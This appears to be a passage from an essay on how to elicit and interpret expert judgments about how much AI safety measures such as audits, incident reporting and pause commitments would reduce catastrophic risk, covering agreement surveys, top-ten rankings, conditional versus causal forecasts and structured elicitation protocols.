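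The same reviewer thought Schuett and colleagues went too far in saying their findings suggest that labs need to improve their risk management. The criticism seems fair, because ratings of what labs should do can't show that labs are falling short unless someone also establishes what they are doing, and Schuett and colleagues had only public information about that.

Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both reviewers nonetheless rated the survey highly and found it valuable for policy, though the second review involved a minor conflict of interest.

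Schuett and colleagues anticipated the complaint about abstract statements in their 2023 paper, where they call the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug". They meant the survey as an early step towards standards and eventually laws, so they wanted to find out which general ideas had support before anyone argued over the details. This is a good defence of the survey for that purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much an audit reduces risk, because that depends on the details of the audit.

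### What the scores are good for

A high score is good evidence that the people surveyed find a practice acceptable. Seven of the 50 practices, including customer screening and capability evaluations, drew no disagreement, and no practice drew disagreement from more than 16.2% of those who rated it. A standards body that proposed any of the popular practices would be unlikely to face many opponents among experts like these. It might still face organised opposition from companies or governments, since the respondents answered as individuals.

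The scores also provide a little evidence about whether experts think a practice raises or lowers risk. An expert who thought that audits made catastrophes more likely, perhaps by giving companies false confidence, would probably need to see large benefits elsewhere to strongly agree that labs should commission them. When 84% strongly agree, we can reasonably infer that few of them expect audits to do harm, but we can't tell whether they expect audits to reduce risk by 1% or 50%.

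Low agreement scores can be more useful than high ones because they show where respondents disagree. Besides the disputes over capability jumps and contact between labs, 13.7% of respondents disagreed that labs should not open-source powerful models (release them for anyone to run and modify) unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. The same share disagreed that labs should treat a significant update to a model much like a new model. Anyone drafting a rule on updates would benefit from knowing why. A high rate of "I don't know" answers suggests a need to explain the idea better and ask again.

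For practices with broad support, the next step is to work out what they should consist of. Schuett and colleagues found that 98% of survey respondents agreed that labs should commission audits. Around the same time, they held a workshop for the people they had invited to take the survey, and 21 attended. The participants said that the field lacked criteria for judging model audits and capability evaluations, and asked what a robust auditing system would look like.

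### Does endorsement predict conduct?

A practice can't reduce risk unless companies carry it out, so high agreement scores would be indirectly relevant to risk if they predicted what companies do. The statement that labs should pause development if they find "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" is a good test of this, because acting on it could cost a company a lot. Its mean score was 1.6 overall and 1.4 among lab staff.

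In September 2023, four months after the survey, Anthropic (2023) made such a promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

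Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

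Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- It has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

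In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover.

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund (2026) note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that it always had an escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version onwards it could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They believe that dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer candour to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also point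 out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

The responses were anonymous, so nobody can match a company's later conduct to its employees' ratings. Schuett and colleagues also state that respondents do not represent their organisations, and most employees don't set company policy. A company's later conduct therefore doesn't show that its staff went back on their answers.

Someone could strongly agree with the 2023 statement and also support Anthropic's decision in 2026 without having changed their mind. "AGI labs should pause" could mean that all of them should pause together, or that each should pause whatever the others do. A respondent who thinks the best outcome is for every lab to pause, and the worst is for only the most careful lab to pause, could hold both views. Participants in the 2023 workshop had raised this problem, saying that labs might give up profit for safety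 only if other labs did too, and that each could tell itself that a less responsible company would otherwise get there first. Survey respondents could not indicate in their answer to the statement whether their support depended on what other labs did.

Two experts who both strongly agree that labs should pause at a "sufficiently dangerous" level of capability could also disagree about whether a model has reached it, because the evidence can be ambiguous. Anthropic found that its own capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.

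One company's change of policy is weak evidence about how endorsement relates to conduct in general. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the rest carry on, had not yet arisen, so the change was to a promise about the future. Companies have also moved towards what the experts wanted in some respects. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. Anthropic also reports that the stricter safeguards it introduced in May 2025, mainly against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, came at a reasonable cost. Companies plausibly follow expert opinion when doing so is affordable and depart from it when following it threatens their position, but these few cases can't establish that.

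The chance that companies will comply with a safety practice matters as much to an estimate of risk as the effect of complying. Suppose experts believe that pausing would cut a 10% risk to 7%, but that there is only a 20% chance that companies would pause when the time came. If a promise to pause has no other effect, it reduces the expected risk by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 percentage points. We can't work out either the chance of compliance or the effect of a pause from a mean agreement score of 1.6.

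## Does it help to ask whether a practice is effective?

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by rewording the statement. They can ask whether audits would effectively reduce a named risk, instead of whether companies should commission audits. They can also tell respondents to assume that companies comply. Risto Uuk and five colleagues took this approach in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, published in November 2024. Their results are more informative about risk than the 2023 scores, but they don't show how large any reduction would be.

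### What the experts rated

Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts, and 76 answered (25%). Twenty-nine specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and eight in critical infrastructure. Only six worked in industry, whereas about half of the respondents to the 2023 survey worked at AI labs.

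The experts rated 27 measures that providers of the largest general-purpose models could take. For each measure, they rated how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four risks taken from the EU's AI Act:

- disruptions of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks
- negative effects on democratic processes, such as elections
- CBRN risks and other serious risks to public health and safety
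- harmful bias and discrimination

The experts answered on the usual five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know" or "not feasible". "Not feasible" was for measures that nobody could yet implement robustly because the science or technology was too immature. The instructions were to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. The experts could also explain their ratings, and wrote about 120 pages of comments.

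Uuk and colleagues had already filtered the list for measures with a plausible connection to reducing risk, and for ones that experts had recommended before. They then narrowed a list of 37 with the help of ratings from 15 people at a conference. Since this removed the weaker candidates, it is not surprising that most of the remaining measures got favourable ratings, and the differences between those ratings are more interesting.

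### Effective against what?

The table shows the percentage of all 76 experts who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would be effective against each risk. The last column shows how many included it in a list of the ten best measures.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 53 |
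| Third-party audits | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
| Advanced access for outside researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| Capability restrictions | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 | 41 |
| Customer screening | 62 | 53 | 70 | 39 | 29 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Staged deployment | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 | 41 |

Incident reporting, which covers near misses and security threats as well as actual harm, had the highest agreement for three of the four risks. Agreement ranged from 70% to 91% for incident reporting, 70% to 86% for pre-deployment risk assessments, and 62% to 87% for third-party audits.

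These ranges are more useful than a single general score because a measure can work well against one risk and poorly against another. Capability restrictions, such as preventing a model from browsing the web or working autonomously for long periods, have an average agreement of 57% over the four risks, and staged deployment has 58%. But 75% of the experts thought capability restrictions would be effective against CBRN risks and only 33% thought so for bias, while staged deployment got between 51% and 62% for every risk. A general question might have hidden this difference, which matters to a regulator concerned mainly with biological weapons or with discrimination.

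In their comments, experts said that safety drills, in which a company rehearses its response to an emergency, suited sudden crises better than slow-moving problems, which are hard to simulate. This helps explain why agreement that drills are effective was 64% for disruptions of critical sectors but 34% for bias.

Agreement was also lower than in 2023, when 98% of respondents agreed that labs should commission audits and 92% that they should deploy powerful models in stages. The two surveys had different panels and described the measures differently, so the change of question may not explain the whole gap. Still, we would expect a gap like this if many experts endorse a practice as responsible without believing that it does much to reduce a particular harm.

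One weakness is that every expert's ratings counted for every risk, whatever their specialism. Sixty-six experts agreed that audits would effectively reduce CBRN risks, but only 12 people on the panel specialised in those risks, so at least 54 of the 66 did not.

As in 2023, the total includes "I don't know" answers, which also lowers the percentages for unfamiliar measures. Two-thirds (66%) agreed that advanced information security would be effective against CBRN risks, which puts it in the bottom half of the list. But 21% didn't know, and 83% of those who gave an opinion agreed.

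### Setting cost and compliance aside

Unlike in the 2023 survey, an expert who thought audits were effective but far too expensive could agree with the statement without endorsing audits. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreeing a measure could reduce a risk does not mean supporting its adoption. Of the factors in the earlier model of how people choose an answer, the question covers only expected risk reduction, not cost, fairness or professional norms.

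Asking whether a measure is effective is unlikely to separate that judgment completely from support for the measure. Someone who dislikes a measure because of its cost may be reluctant to call it effective, and someone who thinks every responsible company should adopt it may overrate its effectiveness. Every statement claimed that a measure would work, so a habit of agreeing would raise the scores here too.

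Asking experts to assume that a practice is executed well also makes their ratings comparable. Otherwise, two experts who agree about what a proper audit would achieve may rate an audit requirement differently because one expects companies to comply and the other expects them to evade it.

The drawback is that the ratings describe measures under ideal conditions. Several participants complained that effectiveness depended on significant "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. Assuming proper execution could also change how the measures rank. Suppose two measures would each cut a 10% risk to 7% if companies carried them out properly, and would otherwise do nothing. If the chance of proper execution is 90% for one and 30% for the other, their expected reductions are 2.7 and 0.9 percentage points, but experts who follow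 the instructions should rate the two equally.

It is not clear that every expert followed the instructions. Several commented that the value of a pre-deployment risk assessment depends heavily on who conducts it, since a company that wants to release a model has a conflict of interest. They also said that audits lack standard evaluation methods and need independent, competent auditors. These concerns are reasonable, but the instructions had asked the experts to assume that most of them did not apply. If some experts lowered their ratings because of these concerns and others did not, the scores mix two different estimates.

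The "not feasible" option was meant to keep doubts about the technology separate from judgments about effectiveness. Experts chose it most often for customer screening (9%), unlearning, which tries to remove specific harmful abilities from a model (8%), and sharing safety cases with a regulator (7%). Uuk and colleagues conclude that at least 91% of experts considered every measure technically feasible. This overstates the result, because the 91% includes everyone who didn't choose "not feasible", even those who answered "I don't know". About 30% answered "I don't know" for unlearning when asked about critical sectors.

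### How much is "effectively"?

The statement doesn't define how much a measure must reduce a risk to do so "effectively". The 87% agreement on audits and CBRN risks combines 43% who strongly agreed and 43% who somewhat agreed (the figures are rounded). We can infer that many experts expect audits to have some worthwhile effect on these risks, but not that they expect a large one. An expert might call audits effective whether they thought audits would remove a twentieth of the risk or half of it.

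Higher agreement doesn't even have to mean a larger average effect. Suppose ten experts all start from a baseline risk of 10%:

| | Experts who expect an effect | Risk they expect with the measure | Agreement that it is effective | Average reduction over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure X | 9 | 9.8% | 90% | 0.18 percentage points |
| Measure Y | 6 | 5% | 60% | 3 percentage points |

Nearly all the experts think X reduces the risk a little. They disagree about whether Y works, but those who think it does expect it to halve the risk. A ranking by agreement puts X first, although the average expected reduction is almost 17 times as large for Y.

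Comparing agreement across risks has the same problem. Agreement on audits was 87% for CBRN risks and 62% for democratic processes, but if the baseline risk to democracy were much higher, audits could still prevent more harm there. The survey didn't measure baseline risks, and couldn't easily have done so, because "negative effects on democratic processes" is a category of harm rather than an event with a date. Some participants asked for more specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, so they could match measures to threats.

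In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 fell from 21% to 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". But they deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The other study named a measure but did not estimate how much it would reduce risk, so neither study gives an effect size for a specific measure.

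### Choosing ten measures

After the ratings, Uuk and colleagues asked each expert to choose the combination of ten measures, out of 27, that would most effectively reduce systemic risks. The experts had to choose between measures they liked and think about how measures work together. Agreement scales don't require either, because experts rate each measure separately.

Audits were on 64% of the lists, more than any other measure. Incident reporting was on 55%, even though it had higher average agreement than audits. For other measures, the two rankings differed much more. Prohibiting high-stakes applications ranked 24th of 27 by average agreement but sixth by number of lists. Giving outside researchers advanced access to models, such as the ability to inspect their inner workings, ranked fourth by average agreement but 14th by number of lists.

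These changes make sense if some measures complement each other and others overlap. A ban on high-stakes applications may achieve more if the company also monitors what people do with its model. Outside researchers may add less once a company has third-party audits. Uuk and colleagues suggest similar explanations, but caution that the survey was complex and that some changes may just reflect inconsistent answers. The ratings also covered one risk at a time, while the lists covered systemic risks in general, so in the lists experts could favour measures against whichever risk worried them most.

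The lists also depend on who was on the panel. The published percentages imply that 17 of the 29 AI safety specialists chose staged deployment, compared with 14 of the other 47 experts, so it would have ranked lower with fewer AI safety specialists. Overall, 41% of the experts chose it, which is not far above the 37% that every measure would get if the experts had picked ten at random.

Uuk and colleagues used the ratings and the lists to recommend eight priority measures. All eight appeared on more than 40% of lists and had majority agreement for every risk. Staged deployment also meets both conditions but is not among the eight, and neither is devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety. Each of these was on 31 experts' lists, only one fewer than input and output filtering, which was selected.

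A top-ten list gives an order for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each measure would reduce risk. An expert who thinks audits would account for most of the risk reduction could submit the same list as one who thinks all ten measures matter equally. The lists also don't show whether the ten measures together would remove 5% of the risk or 80%.

### Best-worst choices and ratings of importance

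Best-worst questions would produce a finer ranking. The researcher shows an expert a few measures at a time, perhaps four, and asks which would reduce a risk most and which would reduce it least. With four measures, each answer settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, because the best ranks above the other three and the middle two rank above the worst. Repeating this with different sets lets the researcher rank all 27 measures, including the favourites, which a top-ten list leaves unordered. Experts cannot agree with everything, so acquiescence is not a problem. But the answers are still relative, so they would stay the same if every expert decided that all the measures were only half as effective as they had thought.

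Researchers can also ask separately how much something matters and how easy it is to achieve. *Expert Survey*, the 2025 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, did this for 105 areas of technical research. It measured importance by agreement that solving an area's main problems would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. It measured tractability by agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

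Asking about importance and tractability separately is useful because it can show why respondents hesitate to support a practice. Access control and interface hardening, a form of security work, scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. A single question about whether funders should support it would have hidden that difference. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 experts, similarly gives separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* instead asked 107 people in 2022 how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. This question is closer to the decision a funder has to make, but an answer could reflect importance, tractability or both.

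The institute multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating to get a "promise" score. The top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5 × 4.25 = 21.25. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated only areas they knew, so its importance score came from three people. If one of them had ticked "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to third.

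Multiplying the scores also treats the numbers on an agreement scale as real quantities. On the institute's scale from 1 to 5, research into how language models reason (5 × 3.5 = 17.5) ranks just above research into evaluation methods (4.14 × 4.2 = 17.4). If the institute had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the same responses would have produced scores of 10.0 and 10.05, reversing the order.

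## How is a change in risk elicited as a probability?

Ratings and rankings leave open how much a measure would reduce a risk, so some researchers ask experts for the size of the reduction directly. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the harmful event, the date and the measure.
2. Ask each expert for the baseline risk.
3. Ask for the risk with the measure.
4. Ask for reasons.
5. Show the experts one another's answers and reasons.
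6. Let them revise their answers.
7. Combine the answers.

Eliciting a change in risk as a probability is slow. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked superforecasters how various events would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and told them to spend about 20 minutes on each question.

### Defining the event and the measure

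Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives a template for questions that people could settle later. Abaluck wants regulators to intervene when the forecast probability of a disaster gets too high, and argues that this requires questions as precise as prediction market contracts. The table shows Abaluck's example next to a version for audits.

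| Component | Abaluck's example | A question about audits |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | From January 1, 2028, US law requires an independent audit of every frontier model before release |
| Outcome and severity | A biological incident kills at least 1 million people | An attack kills at least 10,000 people |
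| Date | By June 1, 2029 | By December 31, 2030 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of AI | Access to GPT-7 was necessary or a substantial factor | Access to an AI model was necessary or a substantial factor |

McCaslin and colleagues' question writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for ways each could go wrong. In a false positive, the event counts as having happened although what the researchers care about has not happened. For example, if the writers had described the attack in the audit question only as "AI-assisted", an attack whose planners used a chatbot to book flights would count. In a false negative, what the researchers care about happens but doesn't count, for example because nobody finds out that the attackers used AI.

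The measure needs to be defined as carefully as the event. The audit question should specify who may do the auditing, what they examine, and whether a company has to act on the findings. It should also describe the alternative, because "no audits" could mean either that no law requires them, although companies may still commission their own, or that no audits take place at all. An expert could reasonably give a different baseline risk for each.

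### Asking for the two probabilities

For events that happen often, a researcher can ask about a proportion, such as how many of 1,000 similar companies will suffer a data breach. AI catastrophes have no comparable set of cases, and for one-off events like these, *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) assumes that researchers ask directly for the probability. The answer then combines the expert's uncertainty about how dangerous the situation is with uncertainty about whether the event will happen, which would remain even if the expert knew how dangerous it was.

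Some studies need a third probability. Williams and colleagues first asked for the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. They then told participants to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus, and asked for the risk with and without safeguards. To find the effect of the safeguards, we compare these two later answers. Comparing the first answer with the answer that assumes safeguards would mix the harm from the new capability with the benefit of the safeguards.

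If p₀ is the baseline risk and p₁ is the risk with the measure, the absolute reduction is p₀ − p₁ and the relative reduction is (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀. A third way to express the change is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.25. An odds ratio below 1 means the measure reduces the risk.

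| Baseline risk | Risk with the measure | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 25% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 25% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points | 25% | 0.38 |

For small risks, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two probabilities. The odds ratio is more useful for large risks, because applying it never produces a probability above 100%. Suppose an expert thinks a new AI capability would double a 10% risk to 20%, and a researcher wants to apply the same effect to a colleague's baseline of 60%. Doubling 60% would give 120%. The change from 10% to 20% is an odds ratio of 2.25, which would raise 60% to about 77%.

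Experts don't need to think in odds, though, because a researcher can ask for two probabilities and calculate the odds ratio from them. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of how researchers ask clinicians about the effects of treatments, notes that odds ratios (on a logarithmic scale) suit statistical models better, but that clinicians may find differences in probability easier to give.

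### Do the answers fit together?

If an expert also estimates how likely it is that the measure will be adopted, and how likely the event is overall, the researcher can check her answers against each other. Let C be the catastrophe and A the adoption of audits. P(C|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that audits are adopted. The laws of probability require that

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

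The overall risk is therefore an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose an expert gives an overall risk of 10%, a 50% chance that audits are adopted, and a 6% risk if they are. Her risk without audits must be 14%, since 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 14% = 10%. If she writes 9% instead, at least one of her four answers needs to change.

McCaslin and colleagues built a simpler version of this check into their survey. They asked for the probability of extinction overall, the probability of some earlier event, and the probability of extinction if that event happened. The product of the second and third can't exceed the first, because extinction after the event is only one way extinction could happen. For example, if an expert gives the event a 50% chance of happening and extinction a 6% chance if it does, the overall risk must be at least 3%, so an overall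 estimate of 2% would be inconsistent. The survey prompted people whose answers failed the check to revise them, and the researchers followed up with anyone whose answers were still inconsistent at the end.

The check catches slips and misunderstandings, but someone with consistent answers may still be badly wrong about the risk.

### "If audits are adopted" and "if audits were imposed"

Even consistent conditional forecasts can mislead about a measure's effect. An expert asked for the risk "if audits are adopted" may imagine the futures in which that happens, and those futures may also differ from the others in many ways besides the audits.

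Suppose an expert thinks the world is equally likely to turn out cautious or reckless. In a cautious world, developers and governments take safety seriously, so audits are likely and the risk would be low even without them.

| | Cautious world | Reckless world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that audits are adopted | 80% | 20% |
| Catastrophe risk without audits | 4% | 20% |
| Catastrophe risk with audits | 3% | 18% |

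Audits reduce the risk by one percentage point in a cautious world and by two in a reckless one, so their average effect can't be more than two points. But suppose a researcher asks for the risk if audits are adopted and the risk if they are not. Of the futures with audits, 80% are cautious, and of the futures without them, 80% are reckless. The correct answers are:

- if audits are adopted: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 18% = 6%
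- if audits are not adopted: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.8%

The gap is 10.8 points. Most of it arises because an expert who learned that audits had been adopted would infer that she probably lives in a cautious world, not because of what audits do.

To find the effect of audits, the researcher has to keep the two worlds equally likely in both answers:

- if audits were imposed: 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 18% = 10.5%
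- if audits were prevented: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%

The causal effect is a reduction of 1.5 points, about a seventh of the gap between the conditional forecasts.

Statisticians write the probability of a catastrophe after imposing audits as P(C|do(A)), as in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013). The notation distinguishes this probability from P(C|A), the probability of a catastrophe given that audits are observed. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) illustrates the difference with the demand for coffee. Expected demand at a price of $7 depends on whether someone observes that price or fixes it from outside, because an observed price carries information about the market conditions that produced it.

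The gap between two conditional forecasts can even have the wrong sign. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a FutureSearch blog post about the company's own forecasting product, gives an example in which the AI model Claude Opus 5 estimated the probability that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its estimate was about 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training frontier models before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't. Read as a causal effect, this would mean that a pause makes such damage nearly eight times as likely. But the model's explanation was that Congress would pass the law so quickly only after a severe shock, and the 62% reflected the damage from that shock. It put the chance of the law at 1.5%, so the coherence formula gives an overall risk of about 8.8%. The forecasts are consistent and arguably sensible, but they would badly mislead a senator deciding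 how to vote.

Paying people for accurate conditional forecasts doesn't solve this. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that traders in a conditional prediction market get their money back if the condition isn't met. Someone betting on a catastrophe "if audits are adopted" therefore only has to consider futures in which audits are adopted, and makes the most money by answering 6%. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight compares these markets to observational studies, where it is also hard to separate the effect of a treatment from differences between the people who get it and those who don't.

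Ordinary conditional forecasts are still right for some purposes. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to find warning signs, so they didn't require the links between events to be causal. An analyst who shares the expert's beliefs and hears that audits have been adopted should lower her estimate to 6%.

A legislator may instead want to know how much a law guaranteeing audits would reduce the overall risk. Allowing for the chance that audits are adopted without the law, the expert's overall risk estimate is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 16.8% = 11.4%. The law would lower it to 10.5%, a reduction of 0.9 percentage points.

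### Wording a causal question

A researcher can ask for the causal effect in at least three ways:

- **Imposed from outside.** "Suppose an audit law comes into force on January 1, 2028, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is or how careful developers are. What is the probability of the attack by the end of 2030? What is it if no such law comes into force, and everything before that date is the same?"
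- **Decided by lottery.** "Suppose a random draw decides whether the audit law comes into force. What is the probability of the attack if the draw goes in favour of the law, and if it goes against it?"
- **World by world.** "How likely is it that leading developers will be mostly cautious in 2028? If they are, what is the probability of the attack with the law and without it? And if they are mostly reckless?"

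The lottery works because a random draw gives the expert no evidence about the kind of world she is in. In the example, she would answer 10.5% and 12%. In the third version, the researcher does the arithmetic, weighting the two worlds equally for both answers. This version also shows where the expert thinks audits would help most, but it works only if the researcher has picked the right worlds to ask about.

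All three should specify how far the estimate should allow for other people's reactions. An audit law might lead companies to drop voluntary safeguards, or lead attackers to switch to models that the law doesn't cover. FutureSearch tells the forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person, and not to "hold everyone else's behavior fixed". This seems right for most policy questions, since a legislator needs to know what would happen after those reactions. But a researcher who wants to know only how well audits detect dangerous models would ask the expert to ignore those reactions.

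FutureSearch says its approach works when a specific person provides the context, will make the decision soon and can't easily reverse it. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* applies the approach to 18 AI safety funding proposals, forecasting what happens if the donor gives nothing, part of the money or all of it. If the donor gives nothing, others may fund the proposal. An audit law fits the conditions less well, because hundreds of legislators decide on it and a later legislature can repeal it. FutureSearch's evidence that the wording works is mostly its own reading of its AI forecaster's reasoning.

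Causal answers don't have to pass the coherence check exactly. In the example, weighting 10.5% and 12% by the 50% chance of adoption gives 11.25%, while the expert's overall risk is 11.4%. The difference isn't a mistake, because the formula applies to P(C|A) and she was asked for P(C|do(A)). A researcher who told her to revise her answers would be pushing her to estimate P(C|A) instead.

An expert may still answer the conditional question by mistake, and reading her reasons is the best way to detect this. If she explains a low forecast by writing that "a country that passes this law must be taking AI seriously", the researcher should explain the question again and ask for a new answer.

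### Very small probabilities

Many experts would put the risk of a specific catastrophe far below 1%. Whole percentages are too coarse for estimates this small, since a slider with 1% steps would record both 0.02% and 0.015% as zero.

A survey can ask for expected frequencies, which *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) says may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%. A fall from 0.02% to 0.015% becomes a fall from 20 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. The denominator should stay the same, because "1 in 5,000" and "1 in 6,667" are hard to compare and some people take the larger number for the larger risk. This advice is for presenting statistics to readers, but an expert choosing between such numbers could easily make the same mistake. The survey can also repeat the expert's answer in a second format and ask for confirmation.

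Experts can use familiar events as reference points when estimating a probability. The chance of getting ten heads in a row with a fair coin is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of getting 20 is about 1 in a million. An expert may find it easier to start by placing the probability of an attack between these two, and then narrow the range.

An expert can also break the event into steps. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a capable group will seriously attempt such an attack, a 20% chance that AI then gives it crucial help, and a 1% chance that the attack succeeds on the required scale after that. Her risk estimate is 10% × 20% × 1% = 0.02%. If audits would cut the 20% to 15%, the total falls to 0.015%. She has to judge only one very small number, and readers can see which step the audits affect.

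Each estimate has to assume that the previous steps have happened. A model that can help plan an attack is probably also better at helping to carry it out, so treating the steps as independent would give the wrong answer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current risk models assume independence, and that the number of possible connections grows quickly, from ten pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten.

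Researchers can also choose a less extreme event. McCaslin and colleagues' question writers adjusted a threshold if it made an outcome almost certain or almost impossible. The probability of an attack that kills 100 people is easier to estimate than the probability of one that kills 10,000, but audits might not reduce the two risks by the same proportion.

### One expert or two groups?

In both McCaslin et al. and Williams et al., each respondent estimated the risk with and without a condition. The alternative is to split the sample at random, ask one half about the risk with audits and the other half about the risk without them, and compare the averages.

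Splitting the sample avoids two ways an expert's first estimate can bias her second. An expert who has just written 12% for the risk without audits can guess that the researcher expects a lower number next, and may give one for that reason. She may also stay too close to 12% because it is in front of her.

But it needs a lot of experts. Williams and colleagues had 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, which would make two groups of 23. If the experts' estimates of the risk had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the groups' averages would have a standard error of about 3 points, twice the 1.5-point effect in the worked example. If all 46 answered both questions, each expert would be compared with herself, so differences in how pessimistic the experts are would no longer distort the comparison. If their individual shifts had a standard deviation of 3 points, the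 standard error would be about 0.4 points.

A split sample also doesn't show how much each expert's estimate shifts. With so few experts available, it usually makes sense to ask everyone both questions in random order. The researcher can then compare the two halves' first answers as a rough test of whether seeing both questions changed the results.

### Reasons, discussion and revision

One expert may expect audits to do little because attackers will use unaudited models, while another may not have thought of this. Structured protocols are meant to help experts share such reasons without letting the most senior or confident person decide the result. Delphi studies do this over several anonymous rounds.

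The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a variation with one discussion between two rounds. *A framework for the estimation of treatment costs of cardiovascular conditions* describes how 115 clinicians followed it. They first answered individually and gave reasons. They then saw one another's anonymized answers with a visual summary, made a final estimate in private, and could check and comment on the researchers' averages. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps for conservation researchers.

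The discussion is not supposed to produce agreement. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, which used IDEA to score issues involving AI and national security, the 33 participants sought a shared understanding of technical terms but not a consensus, and their scores stayed anonymous in both rounds. For a question about audits, the group would need to agree on what counts as an audit but could still disagree about whether audits work.

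In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, experts gave lower and upper estimates along with their best one. In a survey on AI risk, these bounds could show which experts are unsure of their estimates. A researcher should ask for bounds on the change in risk as well as on each probability, because an expert may think that the baseline risk is anywhere from 1% to 30% and still be confident that audits would reduce it by about a tenth.

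*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends an experienced facilitator for the discussion and warns that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to start from, such as test results or past incidents.

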